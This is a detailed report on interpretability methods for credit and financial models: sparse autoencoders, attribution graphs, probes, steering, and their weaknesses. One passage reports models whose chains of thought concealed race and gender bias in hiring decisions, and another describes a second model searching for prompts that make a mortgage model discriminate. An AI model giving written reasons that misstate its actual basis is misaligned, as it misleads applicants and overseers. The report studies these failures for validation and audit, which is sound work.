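Interventions test whether a feature's direction affects the model's output, but not whether the feature's label is correct. If switching off feature 4,127 changes "decline" to "approve", the feature mattered on that file, even if its label is wrong. To test a label such as "irregular income", a validator has to change the text, for instance by rewriting the file so that the applicant's income is regular, and check that the feature stops activating. Forcing a feature to zero may also put the network in a state that no real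 file would produce. SHAP has a similar weakness, because its mixtures describe applicants who do not exist.

### From features to circuits

A list of active features does not show how one led to another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a way to map these links for a single prompt and demonstrated it on an 18-layer language model.

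Each layer of a language model has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, and a *multi-layer perceptron* transforms the information held at each token. The perceptrons are hard to trace because they mix many concepts at once, so the researchers trained a substitute called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the activity entering a perceptron as input and predicts the outputs of that perceptron and the later ones. Replacing the original model's perceptrons with the transcoder produces the *replacement model*.

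The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add *error terms*, the differences between the real perceptrons' outputs and the transcoder's predictions. The replacement model then gives the original output on that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation, a rescaling step, at their values from the original run. According to rakaar's *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary of the method, this makes every interaction between features linear, so software can split each effect exactly among its causes.

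The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another. Peng and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic's work. When a model adds 36 and 59, one feature represents sums of roughly 40 plus 50 and another a final digit of 5, which together lead to 95. When a model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" is active before the second line begins, so the model appears to plan its rhyme, which the researchers confirmed with interventions.

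Fixing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic, but it means the graph can't explain why the model attended to one passage over another. In a loan file, the graph could show how a sentence about an overdraft pushed the model towards "decline", but not why the model didn't attend to a later sentence in which the applicant says she has repaid it.

### A worked example: a loan file

Suppose a language model reads a loan file and has to answer "decline" or "approve". It gives each answer a score, and the *margin* is the score for "decline" minus the score for "approve". On this file the margin is 2.0. If the model picks randomly between the two words according to their probabilities, it will decline about 88% of the time.

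To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat all later layers as linear and all biases as zero. The recorded activity equals the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activity, plus the error that the autoencoder missed. Because the later layers are linear, the margin splits up in the same way:

margin = Σ (activity of feature i × effect per unit of feature i) + effect of the error

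| Part of the activity | Activity | Effect per unit | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Irregular income" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Overdrafts" | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Polite tone" | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Unexplained remainder | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

This explanation seems good, although it leaves a fifth of the margin unaccounted for. Irregular income accounts for 60% of the margin and overdrafts for 25%. The applicant's politeness helped her slightly, and a validator may want to look into that effect.

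Interventions show that the remaining fifth matters more than it seems. Switching off "irregular income" lowers the margin to 0.8, and switching off "overdrafts" as well lowers it to 0.3, so "decline" is still more likely in both cases. If the remaining fifth were also removed, the margin would be −0.1 and "approve" would be more likely. The two named reasons therefore do not fully account for the refusal.

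The remainder is also a net figure, so it could combine one unnamed influence that adds 1.5 with another that subtracts 1.1. The largest reason for the refusal, perhaps the applicant's neighbourhood, would then not appear in the table.

The choice of comparison can change the first reason here, as it did with SHAP. The table compares each feature with zero activity. Suppose we instead compare with a typical file, where "irregular income" has an activity of 2.5, because the lender serves many self-employed people, and "overdrafts" has an activity of zero. Irregular income then adds only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while overdrafts still add 0.5 and become the first reason.

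The later layers of a real network are not linear, so the calculation only predicts the effect of an intervention. A validator can test that prediction by running the intervention. According to the table, switching off "irregular income" will lower the margin by 1.2. If the margin actually falls by only 0.3, the explanation has failed for this file, even if the labels look sensible.

### How much the explanation leaves out

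Sparse autoencoders normally fail to reproduce some of a model's activity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active on any token. These autoencoders reproduced about 89% of the variance in the model's activity. They would not necessarily explain 89% of a decision, because a decision may depend heavily on the missing part or hardly at all.

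Larger autoencoders leave out less, but the improvement is small relative to the increase in size. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of eight sizes on GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 features and a squared error of 2.72. The largest had 128 times as many features (98,304) and a squared error of 1.14, which is 58% lower.

Some of the information an autoencoder loses is useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, showed this in 2025 with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, often logistic regressions, that learn from labelled examples to detect one concept in a network's activity. The team trained probes to recognise prompts from users who intend harm, using either the real activity or the autoencoder's rebuilt version, and measured how often each probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. On a scale where 1 is perfect,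 probes on the rebuilt version scored about 0.002 lower for familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower for new kinds. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data reduced the second gap only to 0.039. A lender that tests its explanations only on last year's applications might therefore miss much of the loss of information.

### Features that change with the autoencoder

#### Size

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders of different sizes find the same features. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Some features only duplicated what the smaller one already had, while others added information it had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the autoencoder half its size.

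Larger autoencoders also merge concepts. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. These decompositions captured only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, but the parts were still meaningful. Given only their descriptions, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

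For the loan file, a smaller autoencoder might produce the reason "irregular income", while a larger one produces "late invoices of a self-employed builder". Neither is wrong, and there is no correct size. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. That is sensible for research, but a bank that chooses the size after seeing the explanations could be choosing the explanation it likes best.

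#### Random seed

Training starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed between runs. On Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On the smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had labels with high scores, so a researcher who looked at only one run would have no reason to doubt them.

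Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found the same problem, though it looks less serious in their results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. More training did not remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% of features after ten billion tokens. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% on Llama, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition of a match. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger models and larger autoencoders, which are closer to what a bank would use.

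More encouragingly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable features did little harm, even when they switched off four times as many of them as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, while the stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings. If this holds for larger models, the features that matter most to a decision would usually turn up again in a second run. However, this is an average result, and a refusal may depend on a rare feature.

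Any one unstable feature may disappear in the next run, but as a group these features cover nearly the same region of the network's activity every time. The autoencoder divides that region differently in each run. Correlated input variables cause a similar problem in SHAP, and grouping may help here as well, since a joint contribution for the whole region should be more stable than the contribution of any one feature.

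A bank could fix the seed and archive the autoencoder so that anyone could reproduce an explanation, but this would not show that another seed would have given the same reasons. Training several autoencoders and reporting only the features that recur would be better evidence that the reasons don't depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the recurring features of many runs. These were more stable than ordinary autoencoders and reproduced the model's activity about as well, though the bank would have to pay for all the runs.

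### Features that miss, and labels that overstate

A feature labeled "irregular income" should be active whenever a file describes irregular income. Researchers usually look only at texts that activate a feature, so they don't see the texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to a feature's known examples, and counted how many of them activated it. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

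Human judges confirmed that the new texts were fair tests, rating 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 85% to 87% for those with about a million features, compared with 92% to 94% for those with about 65,000. These figures may overstate sensitivity, because the researchers could test only common features that still responded to shortened texts, which made up about a fifth of the features they sampled from a million-feature autoencoder.

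One known reason a feature can fail to activate when it should is that a more specific feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that stays off when an "algebra" feature is active. In lending, a feature for irregular income might stay off for a fruit picker because a feature for seasonal work is active. An analyst using the irregular-income feature to count how often irregular income led to a refusal would then miss some of the people it affected most.

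A validator also can't assume that a particular feature works outside the language in which researchers labelled it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. When they translated the texts into French, it did little better than chance and was not active on the French phrase at all. The model itself may still handle several languages in similar ways. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, notes that Anthropic found similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same prompt in three languages.

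Some feature labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with near-perfect accuracy, although its label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. In a loan file, such an error could hide a model's use of national origin.

High scores do not rule out meaningless features either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random parameters. The features could still get high label scores, because even a random network responds to particular words in regular ways. Repeating the autoencoder training with a new seed exposed the problem, since few of these features reappeared. A bank should therefore ask for evidence that features are stable across training runs, as well as a label score. Smith and colleagues add that an average score over all features can mislead, because an autoencoder might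 have thousands of rare, easily labelled features and a few unreadable ones that are active on most texts. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active often.

### Comparison with simple linear probes

If sparse features capture the concepts a model uses, they should help people detect those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 data sets, with tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They compared classifiers built on sparse features with ordinary classifiers built on the raw activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. The sparse-feature classifiers did better on only 2.2% of the data sets. They offered no overall advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or new kinds of text, although the researchers had expected them to help in these conditions.

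Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier Anthropic result had slightly favoured sparse features. When their classifiers used features from every token instead of only the last, sparse features beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of the data sets. That fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to use every token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

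Google DeepMind found similar results when detecting harmful intent. The ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on data sets and tricks not seen in training. The best single sparse feature could not fit the training examples, while classifiers with about 20 features fitted them well but did worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. As a result, Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept them as a tool.

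These tests have limits. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an online post about the first study, objects that the study used the same layer for every task. A model may represent some concepts in a few clean features at another layer, so using one layer throughout would hurt sparse features more than ordinary probes. DeepMind's researchers also admit that harmful intent may be too vague to correspond to a handful of features in any autoencoder.

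Still, if a bank already knows which concept it is worried about, such as a protected characteristic, and has labelled examples, a linear probe is usually the cheaper and better detector. The probe shows only that the information is present in the network, so the bank still needs to intervene on the network or test it with edited files to find out whether the model uses that information.

The 2026 study by Dugan and colleagues gives a more favourable result. To detect AI-written text with a classifier that people could inspect, they discarded every sparse feature whose label scored below 0.7 and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. When both were set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts, the best version detected 81% of AI texts on familiar data, while a specially trained neural network detected 99%. On one set of new data, the best version detected 89% and the network only 53%.

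This does not contradict the earlier studies, because the main competitor was a heavily trained network that had adapted too closely to its training data, not a simple probe. The success also belongs to a new model that replaces the opaque one. When the researchers used sparse features to imitate the opaque network itself, the result copied its failures on new data. For a bank, the analogous product would be a scorecard whose rows are labelled concepts from text. Its last step would be easy to check, though the bank would still have to defend the labels and the network that computes the features. [What happens when researchers try sparse features on financial text is a separate matter.]

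### How often attribution graphs succeed

An attribution graph depends on many features, so their errors can accumulate. If each label had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four labels in a chain of four would be right only 66% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, according to the summary of their work in Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes. The summary concludes that the method is suited to exploration, not to analyzing large batches. It also notes that graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. This matters in lending, where a refusal may result from a feature that blocked an approval.

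A success rate of a quarter is respectable for scientists because they can choose interesting cases, which a lender explaining refusals cannot do. If the rate were the same for loan files, the lender would have no satisfactory graph for about three in four refusals. The figure should not be read as a forecast for lending, because it comes from one company's early work and depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as insight.

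Other people can now check such results because Anthropic has released open-source circuit tracing tools for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. This makes it less likely that the graphs are an artefact of one company's models, but it does not establish a higher success rate.

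### Discovery or proof

Peng and colleagues accept that sparse features did poorly against probes, but argue that those comparisons measure the wrong thing. Detecting harmful intent, for example, involves a concept the researcher already has in mind. Sparse features are more useful, they argue, when nobody knows which concept to look for. A probe can't find unknown concepts, because someone has to choose its target first. Their examples include finding out which themes make people click on headlines, where sparse features produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and finding out what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

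They also argue that an unreliable feature can still be useful, because once it has suggested a concept, people can test the concept without the feature. In the loan example, "polite tone" lowered the margin by 0.1. A validator could take 200 applications, rewrite each in a polite and a blunt version with the same facts, and measure the difference in the model's answers. If the model favours the polite versions, that finding holds even if the autoencoder was badly trained. The test would take a few days, so little work is wasted if there is no difference.

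DeepMind's researchers found that a sparse feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, and doubted that they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise used a sparse feature to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar data set, but they then found the same errors with an ordinary probe. Sparse features may therefore often be a convenient way to find such flaws rather than the only way.

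The argument is convincing for false alarms, which later tests can catch, but much less convincing for omissions. A validator who finds no feature for ethnicity in a lending model has learned little, since the autoencoder may have missed it or split it among several features, or the feature may have the wrong label. Only a direct test, such as a probe or a set of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity, can support the claim that the model ignores ethnicity.

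## Tests of sparse features on financial tasks

Researchers have tested sparse features on invented loan notes, financial news, earnings calls and market data. The features often help with prediction, but there is much less evidence that they explain decisions. Searches of research papers on credit found no test of sparse features on real lending decisions, no direct comparison with SHAP on a lending task, and no documented use in a bank's validation file. The experiments closest to lending looked for representations of race and gender inside language models. In one of them, sparse features missed a signal that a simpler method found.

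### Fair-lending prompts and loan notes

The earliest of these studies, *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon and colleagues, 2024), examined attention *heads* rather than sparse features. It used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads that work in parallel. The researchers asked the model to identify possible violations of US fair-lending law. To find which parts of the model produced the answer, they calculated how much each head contributed to the difference in score between two answers. They then used *activation patching*, in which they ran a clean prompt and a corrupted version, copied part of the activity from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. Three heads, including head 7 of layer 10, pushed towards the expected answer, and two, including head 6 of layer 9, pushed against it.

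Tatsat and Shater, the Barclays analysts, ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 with general finance prompts, such as whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates rise. Head 7 of layer 10 again helped, and head 6 of layer 9 again hindered. These heads may therefore do something general, such as choosing between opposite words, rather than something specific to lending law. A validator who had seen only the first study could easily have labelled them "compliance heads".

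Tatsat and Shater used sparse features from Google's Gemma models. They wrote a few biased sentences about sex, marital status and ethnicity, noted which features responded strongly, and used those features to screen loan notes. Their "bias ratio" is the share of a note's active features that belong to this set. Three biased notes, including one that refused a loan because of high default rates among female entrepreneurs, scored between 0.36 and 0.41. Two neutral notes scored 0.25 and 0.28.

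The screen separated the five notes, but a note about income and debt should score close to zero if the features detect bias. A search for the words "female" and "mother" would also have separated them. The paper gives no error rates on new notes. More importantly, the screen checks for biased wording, so a model that refuses women whose files are neutrally worded would pass.

In another experiment, the researchers *steered* the model by raising the activity of a feature labeled "credit risk" while the model sorted statements about companies into five grades, from very positive to very negative. The number of "very positive" statements it graded correctly rose from 654 to 953. The researchers did not check whether steering an unrelated feature, or asking the model to consider credit risk, would have worked as well, so the improvement is weak evidence that the label is right.

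Tatsat and Shater say these methods can help with model validation and compliance, but that financial firms have not widely adopted them. They concede that finding an important internal part of a model does not always show how much an input such as a credit score influenced the decision. They recommend adding methods that work on any model, a family that includes SHAP.

### Predictions from news and earnings calls

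Sparse features can also serve as inputs to a second, simpler model. In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) used them to predict *earnings surprises*, cases where a company's next reported earnings are well above or below analysts' forecasts. They ran transcripts of 9,324 earnings calls by large US companies from 2012 to 2014 through two Gemma 2 models. They then added up each feature's activity over a call, kept the most informative features, and fitted a logistic regression. With the smaller model, the regression had a 0.657 chance of ranking a random positive surprise above a random negative one, compared with 0.634 for the best classifier on the model's ordinary activity. With the larger model, the sparse-feature regression scored 0.668.

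This small gain came from an uneven comparison. The sparse features covered every token of calls that averaged more than 8,000 words, while the ordinary classifiers used only the activity at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a similar imbalance explained much of the apparent advantage of sparse features in their own tests.

The resulting models are also hard to read because the best versions used 1,500 and 4,500 features. The labels of the top features include urban environments and measurements in a scientific context. Zhang and colleagues consider all of them relevant to corporate earnings, but they took the labels from Neuronpedia and did not test them on the transcripts.

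Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, labelled features more carefully. They chose 46 topics in advance, such as leverage and monetary policy, and had a language model write texts about each. They then assigned features of Gemma 2 9B to the topics that activated them most strongly and selectively, which left 7,278 of the original 131,072. When they increased the activation of the derivatives features and asked the model for any three finance concepts, it gave words such as "option" and "straddle". The labels therefore predict what the features make the model write. Some labels may still be too specific. For example, Neuronpedia gives the feature they used for risk aversion a broader label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

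They also used the labelled features to predict stock returns from about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts. A trading strategy based on these predictions had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for a strategy that used the model's ordinary activity. But the ordinary activity came from the last layer, while the sparse features seem to have come from a middle one, so the layer may explain part of the difference. In *SAE-FiRE*, moving from layer 12 to layer 20 of the smaller model lowered the score from 0.657 to 0.635. The stock-return predictions were right 51.45% of the time with sparse features and 50.90% without. A gain this small can be profitable over thousands of trades, but a lender has to justify each refusal separately.

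In *Interpretable company similarity with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Molinari, Shao and colleagues grouped companies by the sparse features of their descriptions. These groups matched companies with similar monthly returns better than official industry codes or groups built from *embeddings* (lists of numbers that summarise a text) did. A bank might use such groups to check whether many of its business borrowers face the same risks, and the shared features would show why two firms are in the same group. The study involved no decisions about companies, so it can't show whether sparse features explain decisions.

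### From active features to reasons

Chen and colleagues come closer to explaining individual outputs. They gave Gemma 2 9B articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether each would raise or lower 14 economic quantities. For each article and feature they calculated:

contribution = Σ (activity at a token × slope at that token)

The sum includes all the article's tokens. The slope measures how much a small increase in the feature's activity would shift the model from "decrease" towards "increase", on a logarithmic scale. This is the same calculation as in the loan-file example, except that the slopes come from a real network. They are accurate only for small changes, so each contribution is an estimate.

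Corporate finance topics made up 61% of the contributions to forecasts of business investment, and financial markets were the largest theme in forecasts of corporate bond rates. These topics are plausible, but that does not show that the contributions are accurate.

The study also used steering to correct a mistake. For the 2008 financial crisis, the model forecast that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. When asked about a housing crisis, the model answered that nervous investors would buy Treasury bills and push rates up, although such buying pushes rates down. The researchers raised a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds, and the model's forecasts then closely followed the professionals' forecasts. This shows that the feature can change the forecast, but not that low activation of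 the feature caused the mistake. The researchers also knew the right answer when they chose the feature.

Steering may still be a cleaner test than changing the instructions. In one experiment, the model had to choose between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million. Telling it to be more and more risk-averse eventually made it choose the $7 million one, but raising the risk-aversion feature never did. A validator who adds "be more cautious" to a lending prompt could similarly change more than the model's caution.

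An active feature may also have little effect on the model's decision. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tracked 24 sparse features for risk while a model processed financial documents. In the shortest documents tested, these features were about 60 times as active when the document stated a risk as when it was neutral. In much longer documents, they were about 30 times as active. At the point where the model made its decision, the features' activity no longer differed between risky and neutral documents, even when the model's behaviour did. Strong activity in a "missed payments" feature would therefore show that the model had detected the missed payments in a loan file, but not that they led to the refusal.

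### A perfect result that disappeared

Sparse features can match meaningful categories simply because of how researchers set up the experiment, as Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found in their own work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. Mamba is a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, and its *selective gate* controls how much each new input changes that summary. The researchers trained a six-layer Mamba on daily data from 2004 to 2025 for 50 large US companies, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activity.

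In an earlier version of the study, the sparse features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.) But the researchers had defined these market types partly from the network's inputs, such as the gap between long and short interest rates, and had also trained the network to recognise the types as a side task. When they removed three of the overlapping inputs and the side task, the score fell to 0.398. Keeping only those inputs or only the side task gave at most about 0.40, so the perfect score depended on both.

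| F1 score after the controls | Original market labels | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features of the trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Sparse features of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |

The independent labels come from data the network did not receive, and random guessing scores 0.315 on them. The sparse features did barely better than guessing, and no better overall than a simple model on the raw inputs.

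The original result had passed the usual checks. It held up in financial crises, and the score dropped when the researchers randomised the labels. These checks could not reveal the problem because the inputs and labels overlapped in every period. An earlier finding about the gate also disappeared with the controls in place. The researchers had described one layer as a crisis detector and others as noise filters, but the gate now differed by only about 1% between falling and rising markets in every layer.

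A few features did survive, including one that had a correlation of 0.79 with a financial stress index that was not among the inputs. The study is also limited evidence against sparse features because the network could not predict returns on new data and may have learned little about markets.

A bank could make the same mistake with a fraud-detection network. Suppose the network receives the number of foreign transactions as an input, and a validator uses that number to label some customers as "travelling". A sparse feature that matches the label would show only that the network retains that input. The validator could detect the problem by repeating the analysis on an untrained network and with a simple model on the raw inputs.

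### The model's own written reasons

A bank that uses a language model can prompt it to explain its answers. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, known as *chain of thought*, or justify the answer afterwards. This takes few resources, works with closed models, and produces text that a loan officer can read. But the earlier evidence on self-explanations suggests that the text may be only partly faithful.

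Chen and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to choose the topics that mattered to each forecast and give them weights adding up to 100. They then compared these weights with the topics' internal contributions. The two agreed well for some of the 14 quantities, but for four the correlation was not statistically significant. One of these four was the Treasury bill rate, which the model had also forecast badly.

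The paper's abstract calls this a "stark disconnect", which is stronger than the results support. The internal contributions are estimates. They come from a prompt that asked only for a one-letter answer, while the weights come from a longer prompt that also asked for topics, so the model may have worked differently in the two cases. The comparison also uses averages over many articles, so it can't show how often the written reasons were wrong about a particular article. Still, the comparison shows that a bank can't treat the two kinds of explanation as interchangeable.

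Stronger evidence that written reasons can hide discrimination comes from hiring rather than finance. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested several commercial and open-weight models on job applications. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or gender. Models could also infer an applicant's background from clues such as the college attended. Their chains of thought showed none of this bias.

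The researchers then found internal directions linked to race and gender and neutralised them, which usually reduced the bias to less than 1%. These directions had therefore contributed to the decisions, even though the written reasons gave other explanations. A lender that copied such reasons into its refusal letters could discriminate while giving every applicant a plausible explanation. However, comparing interview rates was enough to reveal the bias, so a bank would not need sparse features to discover this kind of problem.

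*Sparse Reasoning Chains* describes an attempt to combine the two approaches for financial risk assessment. An autoencoder extracts concepts from a model's activity, and a language model turns them into a narrative with supporting evidence from the text. According to the abstract, the narratives for earnings calls were more faithful than the model's own explanations and more coherent than a plain list of internal features. The abstract gives no figures or method for measuring faithfulness. The language model could also introduce errors when it writes the narrative, as language models did when they put SHAP results into words.

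### Race inside a mortgage model

A model can also treat groups equally and still represent race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), of the Bank of England, studied this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary paper that does not represent the Bank's views. They used 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and location, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Gemma 3 12B had to answer A for approval or B for refusal.

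The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. It gave different answers to the two applications in only 22 pairs, and the differences favored each group almost equally often. A standard test of outcomes would therefore have found no discrimination.

The researchers then averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two applications in each pair to get a direction associated with race. They took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added multiples of this direction to the model's activity. In some of the middle layers, a multiple of 40 turned almost every approval into a refusal. Subtracting the direction for applications with Black-associated names had little effect. In a second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, this imbalance was reversed, and in Llama 3.1 8B the method did not produce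 reliable changes.

These interventions were much larger than the differences between real pairs of applications. They show that the race direction can change a decision, but the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it rarely did so in normal use. The researchers repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group and found much weaker effects. However, those directions were also shorter, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller intervention. The comparison would have been more convincing if the directions had been the same length.

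The hidden signal may still be a practical weakness. A second language model searched for instructions that did not mention race but would make the mortgage model discriminate. One set told the mortgage model to judge an applicant's "social credibility" from name, region and other details, and it approved 37.6% of applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. Another set produced a gap of less than two percentage points, so the effect depended heavily on the wording. A bank would be wise to repeat its discrimination tests whenever it edits its lending prompt.

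Tripathy and Buckmann applied published sparse autoencoders at four layers and looked for features whose activity differed by race after accounting for the credit variables, but none of the features they found had a racial meaning. The model may spread information about race over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. In either case, a validator who searched the feature labels for race would have found nothing, although simply averaging differences was enough to find a direction that could reverse decisions. The experiment allowed only one-letter answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would have mentioned race in written reasons.

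### How close the tests come to real lending

The closest test to one on real credit files also uses directions instead of sparse features. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) converted the 20 variables in each of 1,000 applicant profiles from the South German Credit data set into text. They asked several language models to rate each applicant as a good or bad risk. In one test, they changed the stated gender. In the other, they left gender unknown and shifted the model's activity along a gender direction learned from a separate set of sentences containing gender stereotypes.

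Changing the stated gender altered Llama 3.1 8B's average predicted chance of bad credit by less than one percentage point. The internal test gave a sensitivity of about 5%, and the male direction raised the predicted risk. Unlike those in the mortgage study, the interventions stayed within the range of gender signals that the model normally produces, so the result is more relevant to ordinary use.

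The researchers suggest that changing one word misses gender information carried by other details. Across their decision tasks, tests that changed only the text found more bias when the text contained strong indirect clues to gender, which supports this explanation. But a direction learned from stereotypes may also reflect associations with jobs or personality, so some of the 5% may not be an effect of gender itself. Cyberey and colleagues report that their method had little effect on other relevant variables.

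The profiles describe real applicants, but no lender used these models to decide on their loans, and the study did not examine written reasons or compare its results with SHAP. Banks also have little publicly known involvement in sparse-feature research. The Barclays analysts presented the views in their paper as their own, not the bank's, and Crédit Agricole funded *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a study of sparse features in models that classify text. Neither paper documents a bank using sparse features to validate a model, though banks seldom publish their validation files.

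A direct comparison with SHAP would also need cases where the true reason is known, which real lending data cannot provide. Researchers could create such cases by training a language model to refuse loan applications for a chosen reason, such as temporary work. They could then check whether SHAP, sparse features or the model's own explanation identified that reason, but none of these studies did so.

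## US model risk guidance of 2026 and its exclusion of generative AI

US bank supervisors allow validators to use feature-level explanations but do not require them, and having one doesn't prove that a bank followed the guidance. The guidance also excludes generative AI, the kind of model for which researchers built most sparse-feature tools. The open question is whether sparse features would improve validation. For the neural networks still in scope, they would mainly help validators decide what to test.

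### What the guidance covers

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The new guidance, known as SR 26-2, accompanied the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and also replaced a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people had found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive but unclear in key areas.

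In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the 2011 definition was broader. A lender's scorecard probably still counts as a model because a statistical method produced its weights, even though using it takes only addition.

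How closely a bank should examine a model depends largely on its *materiality*, which combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions rely on the output) and purpose. A model that helps meet a regulatory requirement, for example, generally carries more risk than one that does not. For a model it judges immaterial, a bank may do little more than list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Training and testing an autoencoder takes money and scarce skills, so under this approach only a material model at a fairly large bank would justify the effort.

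The agencies also describe *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people who have the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Expertise may be the hardest of these to find for sparse features. A validator who can't tell a well-trained autoencoder from a poor one can't effectively challenge the results a developer presents from it.

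The three components of validation are conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The sentence most relevant to explanations comes under conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory may be important for some models, but consider that assessments such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be "more practical" for others.

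This suits neural networks, because no economic theory predicts what their millions of parameters should be. But the agencies do not define or name any interpretability measures. SHAP and sparse features could both qualify, and a bank could also choose benchmarking instead.

According to the agencies, non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely because its validation file contains no explanation of a model's internals, but might still have grounds to act if the bank relied heavily on a model that nobody there understood.

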